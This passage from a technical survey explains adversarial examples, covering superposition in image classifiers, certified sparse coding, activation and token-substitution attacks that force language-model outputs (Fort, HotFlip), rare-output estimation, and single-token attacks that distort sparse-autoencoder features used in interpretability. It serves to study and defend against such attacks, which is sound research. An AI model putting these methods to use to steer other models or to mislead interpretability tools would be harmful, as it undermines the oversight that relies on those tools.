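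The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when the models stored features in opposite pairs, so that each feature interfered with only one other. The number of features per dimension is therefore not enough to predict a model's vulnerability, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' point about arrangement.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training the toy models on adversarial examples. At a given sparsity, the robust models stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined most closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one. This is the best evidence that robustness and superposition are connected and don't just both depend on the data, since the training data had the same sparsity in both cases.

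Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers also apply to language models, approximates a layer's values using a few directions chosen from a long list. Heavy overlap between features should make this harder. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes, more robust networks had smaller reconstruction errors with the same number of directions.

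Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of another explanation, but adversarial training might confine a layer's values to fewer dimensions. The values would then be easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped as much as before.

Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' directions than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the average count was 126 for clean images, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples. We would expect this if attacks work by combining many small interferences, but an autoencoder might also activate more directions for any unfamiliar kind of input.

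The two researchers think superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish this, because they couldn't change superposition in a real network and see how its robustness changed.

### Fragile patterns in the data

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper is a reply to an earlier one by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data. In their account, images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the sturdier ones that people use.

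Their best-known experiment perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet new networks trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labelled images surprisingly well. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the target classes.

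The two accounts are compatible, and both may be partly right. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it orthogonally to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one where it interferes with them. Still, there are places where the accounts lead to different predictions:

- If the data contain no fragile patterns, only superposition predicts adversarial examples. The block task with independent inputs is such a case, since each number is evidence for its own class and nothing else. Compressed networks were vulnerable there and uncompressed ones weren't.
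- If a perturbation exploits a pattern in the data, it should fool any network that has learned the pattern. If it exploits interference, it should transfer only to networks with similar overlaps. The 5% transfer rate in the block task fits the second prediction.
- Interference peculiar to one network should teach another network nothing about real images. The relabelling experiment therefore favours Ilyas and colleagues, unless the networks share an arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack combines small activations of many useful features, so a new network can learn from them.
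- Giving a layer more dimensions while keeping the data the same should make a network more robust if superposition is the main cause. It did so in the block task but not in the vision transformers.

The evidence thus favours superposition as the cause of adversarial examples in artificial tasks, and leans towards the data as the cause in images. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that neither explains all adversarial examples for images. He searched for and found perturbations that fool one network but hardly transfer to others trained in the same way. Networks trained on these perturbations learned almost nothing about clean images. Such perturbations look like faults of a single network, although ordinary attacks don't usually produce them.

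The link between the number of stored features and vulnerability also fits both readings, because a network that has learned more features has more interference and more real patterns for an attacker to exploit.

### Matching a whole representation

An attacker can try to set all of a layer's coefficients at once. Sara Sabour and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015). They took a source image $x$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and looked for a small perturbation that gives the source the guide's hidden values:

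$$\min_\delta \; \|h(x+\delta) - h(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This problem does not use class labels. With changes typically limited to 10 brightness levels out of 255, the altered photographs still looked like the source to a person, but their hidden values closely resembled the guide's. The network's later layers therefore process the altered picture much as they would process the guide.

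If the required change in the hidden values is a small vector $D$, the first-order estimate of the $\ell_2$ cost is

$$\sqrt{D^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} D}$$

provided the input can move the layer in every direction. This is never less than the estimated cost of moving a single coefficient by the same amount as $D$ does, because the attacker now has to control all the others too. The cost is highest when $D$ points in a direction to which the layer hardly responds. Between two unrelated photographs the change isn't small, so Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS and many gradients instead of this estimate.

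The four-feature example shows how compression helps such an attacker. Let the source be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the guide $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Changing the source into the guide takes an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.41. But the input $(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0)$ has the same two hidden values as the guide, because its first and third features cancel, so all later layers produce the same outputs for both. This input is only 1.22 from the source.

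### Limiting which coefficients switch on

For one kind of encoder, there is a guaranteed limit on how much a perturbation can change the coefficients. In Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, the encoder has a dictionary $D$ of $p$ unit-length directions, called atoms. It describes each input as a combination of a few of them by solving

$$\varphi(x) = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

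A larger $\lambda$ makes more coefficients exactly zero. A linear classifier then takes the code $\varphi(x)$ as input. The coefficients aren't simple projections of the input onto the atoms, because when one atom accounts for part of the input, less remains for overlapping atoms.

Whether an atom is active depends on its correlation with the residual, the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. For an active atom $D_i$ the absolute correlation is exactly $\lambda$, and for an inactive one it is at most $\lambda$. The slack

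$$\lambda - |D_i \cdot (x - D\varphi(x))|$$

therefore measures how far an atom is from switching on. It plays the part that the negative value before a ReLU played earlier. The encoder gap $\tau_s$, an idea that Sulam and colleagues take from earlier work by Nishant Mehta and Alexander Gray, is the $(s+1)$-th smallest slack. If it is positive, at least $p - s$ atoms are inactive with a slack of $\tau_s$ or more.

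These atoms all stay inactive under any perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm is below $\tau_s/2$. The factor of two arises because a perturbation of length $\nu$ moves the input by $\nu$ and can move its reconstruction $D\varphi(x)$ by up to $\nu$, so the correlation of any atom with the residual changes by at most $2\nu$. An active atom may still switch off, so the set of active atoms can change.

The three directions at 120 degrees can serve as a dictionary. Let the input be $(1, 0)$, which lies along the first atom, and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. The code is $(0.8, 0, 0)$ and the residual is $(0.2, 0)$. The residual's correlation with each of the other atoms is −0.1, so both have a slack of 0.1. With $s = 1$, the guarantee is that no perturbation shorter than 0.05 switches either of them on. The shortest perturbation that actually reaches the threshold has length 0.115 and is at right angles to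 the first atom. Moving the input along the first atom doesn't affect the other two, because the first coefficient absorbs the change.

To certify the prediction, Sulam and colleagues also need to know how far the code can move. Let $\eta_s$ measure how much the dictionary can distort the squared length of a code with $s$ nonzero entries. More overlap between atoms generally makes it larger. If $\tau_s$ exceeds $2\nu$, a perturbation of length $\nu$ moves the code by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. The prediction then can't change as long as

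$$\nu \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{m(x)\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin and $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The second term is a margin divided by a limit on how fast it can fall, as in other certificates. The first makes sure that the limit applies, by keeping the code sparse.

They trained two such models on MNIST with 256 atoms each. On 200 test images, the certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, without classifying thousands of noisy copies. But no slack can exceed $\lambda$, so the certified distance cannot exceed $\lambda/2$. This limit is 0.10 for one model and 0.15 for the other, where the theory assumes images of length at most 1. Increasing $\lambda$ raises the limit but gives the classifier a cruder description of each image.

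## Changing a language model's activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker who types text can only swap whole tokens, such as "cat" for "dog", and can't make a change as small as shifting a pixel by 1/255. Inside the model, the embedding layer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and each later layer updates the vector at each position. Researchers call these vectors activations. Activations can change by any amount, so the gradient methods used on images also work on them.

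### How many output tokens an attacker can control

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much text such an attack can force a model to produce. Fort took a random context and a random sequence of $t$ target tokens, and added a perturbation to the activations of the first $a$ context tokens, just after the embedding layer. An optimizer then adjusted the perturbation for 300 steps, using gradients to make the target tokens more likely.

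The longer the target sequence, the smaller the share of its tokens that the model ranks first. Fort defines $t_{\max}$ as the length at which this share falls to 50%, and finds that

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of each activation's dimensions that the attacker controls. A single perturbation may also have to work on $n$ contexts at once, each with its own target. The constant $\kappa$, the attack multiplier, differs between models. For Pythia-1.4B, $t_{\max}$ was 124 with one attacked token and 910 with eight. At $t_{\max}$, the model produces only about half of the target tokens correctly, although Fort describes the result as exact control of over a hundred tokens.

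To compare models, he counts bits. An activation has $d$ numbers of $p = 16$ bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V \approx 50{,}000$ takes $\log_2 V \approx 15.6$ bits. The attack resistance is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

For the smallest Pythia model, this is (512 × 16) / (24.2 × 15.6), or 21.7. The table's results are from the longer version of the study, Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*.

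| Model | Dimension $d$ | Attack multiplier $\kappa$ | Attack resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort's summary gives a stable range of about 16 to 25, which roughly fits the Pythia models but none of the other three. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have activations of the same dimension, but their multipliers differ by a factor of three. The number of dimensions clearly matters, but so does something else about the model.

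The attacked token can be far from the text it controls. On Pythia-70M, placing up to about 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference, and with 2,000 the multiplier was still about 8.

### Controlled dimensions and perturbation length

Fort takes the scaling law as support for the idea that adversarial examples arise when the input has many more dimensions than the output. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, has 3,072 input dimensions and only ten classes. With language models, he could vary both the input and output dimensions, and he found that attacks stop working when the output has too many dimensions relative to the number the attacker controls.

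That result is about how many numbers an attacker needs to control, and it gives little information about how much those numbers have to change. Fort set no limit on the perturbation's size. In one example, the attack changes 25 of the 1,024 dimensions of the first token's activation, and the model completes "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The largest of the 25 changes is 8.2, and together they have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 17.7. Another model could have the same attack resistance but require changes only a tenth as large, which would make it much more fragile as measured by the smallest perturbation that changes its output.

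The first-order rule does suggest a link between the two quantities. If every coordinate has a gradient of similar size, controlling four times as many coordinates doubles the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm and halves the perturbation needed for a small change. Testing this would require a minimum-norm attack with a fixed target length.

Most users of a language model can't set its activations. Fort points to two exceptions: systems that insert retrieved documents as activations, and models that convert images into activations alongside the text.

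### Substituting tokens

For comparison, Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token context. He went through the positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each one, and kept the best one. Forcing one target token took 11.7 replacements, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. On average, the attacker must replace about eight tokens per output token, while perturbing the activation of a single token controls about 24 output tokens.

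Much of this gap comes from how much information the attacker controls, which is 15.6 bits when choosing a token and 8,192 bits when choosing an activation. If every bit were equally useful, the token attack's multiplier would be about 0.002 times the activation attack's. The measured ratio was 0.005, which Fort considers a close match for such a simple theory. Attack resistance, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit, is 8.3 for the token attack and 21.7 for the activation attack.

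The remaining factor of 2.6 could arise because, as Fort notes, the model probably doesn't use all 16 bits of each number. If only about six of them mattered, the two resistances would be equal. The token figure is also uncertain. A search that fixes one position at a time can miss good combinations, so a better search might need fewer replacements.

### Scoring a replacement with the gradient

Trying every token at one position takes about 50,000 runs of the model. A gradient can estimate the effects of all these substitutions at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) introduced this method for character-level text classifiers.

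Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing $a$ with $b$ is a perturbation of $e_b - e_a$, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the chosen character and a 0 for every other. Their score is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every character at every position. For a text of 300 characters and an alphabet of 70, measuring the loss after each possible single-character substitution would take 20,700 forward passes.

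The estimate is only as good as the linear approximation over the whole distance between the two embeddings. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the current token's is (1, 1), and the loss after a change of $(s, t)$ is

$$L = 2 + 2s + t - 1.5s^2$$

The gradient at the current token is (2, 1). The table compares three candidates.

| Candidate | Embedding | Distance | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
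|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.1) | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| B | (1.5, 1.0) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| C | (3.0, 2.0) | 2.24 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The score ranks C first by a wide margin, but C lowers the loss, and B is the best choice. C lies exactly along the gradient, but the step to it is too long. Moving halfway to C would raise the loss by 1.0, more than any of the three candidates would. An image attack could take that shorter step, but a token attack can't, because no token has that embedding.

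The score also tends to rank such mistakes highly, because at a given angle to the gradient it grows in proportion to the distance between the embeddings. The most distant tokens therefore get the highest scores, although local linearity is least likely to hold for them. Attacks usually use the score only to shortlist candidates, and then run the model on the shortlist.

### What HotFlip found

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Using a search that kept the ten best sequences of edits at each step, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of stories with at least 90% confidence, while changing at most 10% of the characters. The edits hardly affected people, whose median accuracy fell from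 87.5% to 85.7%.

Changing one character in a word can greatly change the model's internal vector for that word. After one such change, the original word was often not among the five nearest neighbours of the altered word's vector.

Whole words are harder to replace without changing the meaning. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, among other conditions. With one or two replacements, the attack succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. The cosine condition limits the angle between the embeddings but not the distance, since their lengths can differ.

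They also compared training on real character changes with an earlier method by Takeru Miyato and colleagues, which adds adversarial noise to the embeddings. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of stories after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with embedding noise, and 69.3% after training on real changes. This suggests that robustness to altered embeddings that match no real text only partly carries over to changes in the text itself. The comparison favours training on real changes, though, because the test used the same kind of change.

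Perturbing continuous vectors has an advantage when suitable text is hard to find. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, mentions latent adversarial training, which looks for activations that cause an undesirable output without needing an input that produces those activations.

### When tokens interact

Even if the score for each replacement is accurate, the sum of the scores may not equal the effect of making the replacements together. Suppose the logit for some output is 10 when the last two tokens of the text match, and 0 otherwise. This logit is $10\,x \cdot y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the one-hot vectors of the two tokens. For a text ending in "cat dog", the gradient correctly predicts that replacing "cat" with "dog" would raise the logit by 10, and so would replacing "dog" with "cat". The two scores sum to 20, but making both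 changes gives "dog cat", and the logit is still 0.

For this reason, HotFlip's search recomputes the gradient after each change. During training, Ebrahimi and colleagues skipped this step to save time and made all the best-scoring changes at once.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a problem where such interactions matter. They estimated how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next token, when the true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In the roughly 65,000 model runs they allowed, ordinary sampling would usually fail to produce the token even once. They instead sampled from a distribution $q$ that makes the token more likely, and corrected for the change by weighting each success by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution.

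One of their methods builds $q$ from the first-order token score. At position $i$, it draws token $v$ with probability

$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the one-hot entry for $v$, averaged over many inputs, and $T$ is an adjustable temperature. The method samples each position independently.

This method can't find matching pairs. In the example above, with 1,000 equally likely tokens, the gradient at any one input is largest for the token that would complete a match. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is 10/1,000 = 0.01 for every token, so no token becomes more likely than the others, and the last two tokens still match only once in 1,000 samples.

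A second method avoids the averaging. It changes the input one token at a time, using the gradient at the current input to propose each new token and the model's actual logits to decide whether to accept it. Wu and Hilton tested both methods on three small transformers and eight kinds of random text, such as English words and Python code. The table shows the average loss, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

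| Layers in the model | Averaged token scores | Walk with current gradients | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.62 |

The difference was largest for prompts with a pattern, such as "A for American R for Return", where the model has to continue with a word that fits the last letter. In the one-layer model, averaged scores had a lower loss than the walk (0.80 compared with 1.23). In the four-layer model, the walk had a loss of 0.55, while averaged scores had a loss of 2.30, barely below the 2.50 of a constant guess.

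Wu and Hilton believe that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. The results fit this explanation, but a four-layer model is still very small, and the pattern has exceptions. On random English and Spanish words, for example, averaged scores were more accurate than the walk even in the four-layer model.

### One-token changes to features

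Token replacements can also target internal coefficients. In language models, researchers usually define these coefficients with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton and Lewis applied to image classifiers. It computes the coefficients $z$ from an activation $h$, then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \phi(W h + b), \qquad h \approx W' z + b'$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest values, and others keep every value above a threshold. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

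Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much one token can change a sparse autoencoder's description of a language model's activations. They used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, with autoencoders of up to 131,000 features. The texts came from four datasets of harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art and science. The attack either added one token at the end or replaced one token. It used gradients to shortlist candidate tokens, then chose among them by checking the features each one actually produced.

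The overlap between two texts is the share of their most active features that they have in common. The aim of one attack was to make a text's features resemble those of an unrelated text. Changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raised the text's overlap with a headline about a runner from 27% to 61%. In general, a single token nearly doubled the overlap.

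The other attack changed a text's features as much as possible, leaving an overlap of roughly 20–30% with the original features. Unrelated texts share 27–29% of their features in the examples that Li and colleagues give, so after this attack a sentence shares about as many features with its original version as with an unrelated sentence.

Li and colleagues could switch on or off over 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The attacks consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations. The researchers suspect that many of these are dead, meaning no input activates them.

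### The autoencoder or the model

These results could mean either that the token barely moves the model's activation and the autoencoder amplifies the change, or that the token moves the activation a long way and the autoencoder represents the change accurately.

The first is possible because $\phi$ has sharp thresholds. Before $\phi$ is applied, each coefficient is a linear function of $h$, so the first-order rule gives the exact size of the smallest $\ell_2$ change in $h$ that switches a feature on. That size is the gap to the threshold divided by the length of the feature's row of $W$. For example, a feature at 0.58 with a threshold of 0.60 and a row of length 1 needs a change of only 0.02. Many of the 131,000 features could be this close. The overlap counts a feature just above its threshold the same as one far above it, provided both are among the most active.

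Li and colleagues favour this explanation. In the version published in 2026, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, they conclude that the attacks didn't notably affect the model's own activations. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to detect one concept, such as whether a review is positive. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the concept 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often than before.

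That shows that one broad concept per dataset survived, but not how far the activation moved. Each classifier measures a single direction out of thousands, so a large movement at right angles to that direction wouldn't change the classifier's result. Li and colleagues also found that the models' summaries of the altered texts rarely mentioned the new token, but an activation can change without changing the output.

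Daniel (2024) moved activations in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small by measured distances and recorded how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. Two real activations in that layer are 81.6 apart on average. When he moved activations in the direction of one kind of autoencoder's reconstruction errors, the probabilities changed little until the activations had moved about 50, more than half that average distance.

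His results also suggest that autoencoder features aren't arbitrary, because moving activations along a feature's direction changed the output more than moving them in a completely random direction. Compared with random directions that vary in the same way as real activations, features had a larger effect for some autoencoders and a smaller effect for others. The experiment changed activations directly, so it can't show how far a new token would move them.

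Three other results from Li and colleagues leave room for the second explanation:

- Replacing a word with a synonym, without any search for a damaging one, reduced the overlap by about 30%. Sharp thresholds could cause this, but so could a real response to a different word.
- Attacks that push features away from the original worked better in deeper layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model, and suggest that small changes to the input can lead to disproportionately large changes in its activations.
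- Perturbations found on one model still worked on another, though less well. The two models have different autoencoders, so quirks of one autoencoder can't be the only cause.

The new token may also change the text's meaning. Li and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, but "sales" and "defenses" mean different things. Another of their attacks inserts the programming term "UITableView" into a headline about office supplies. A faithful description of the altered text should include some new features. Because replacing a word can change the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted word replacements, and they found few attacks that met their conditions.

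The synonym test is the best evidence that the list of active features is unstable, because synonyms hardly change the meaning. But synonyms never switched the individually selected features on or off. Li and colleagues say that their results are not a judgment against sparse autoencoders, and suggest filtering out unreliable features. Comparing how far each attack moves $h$ with the distance to each feature's threshold would show how much of the instability comes from the autoencoder.
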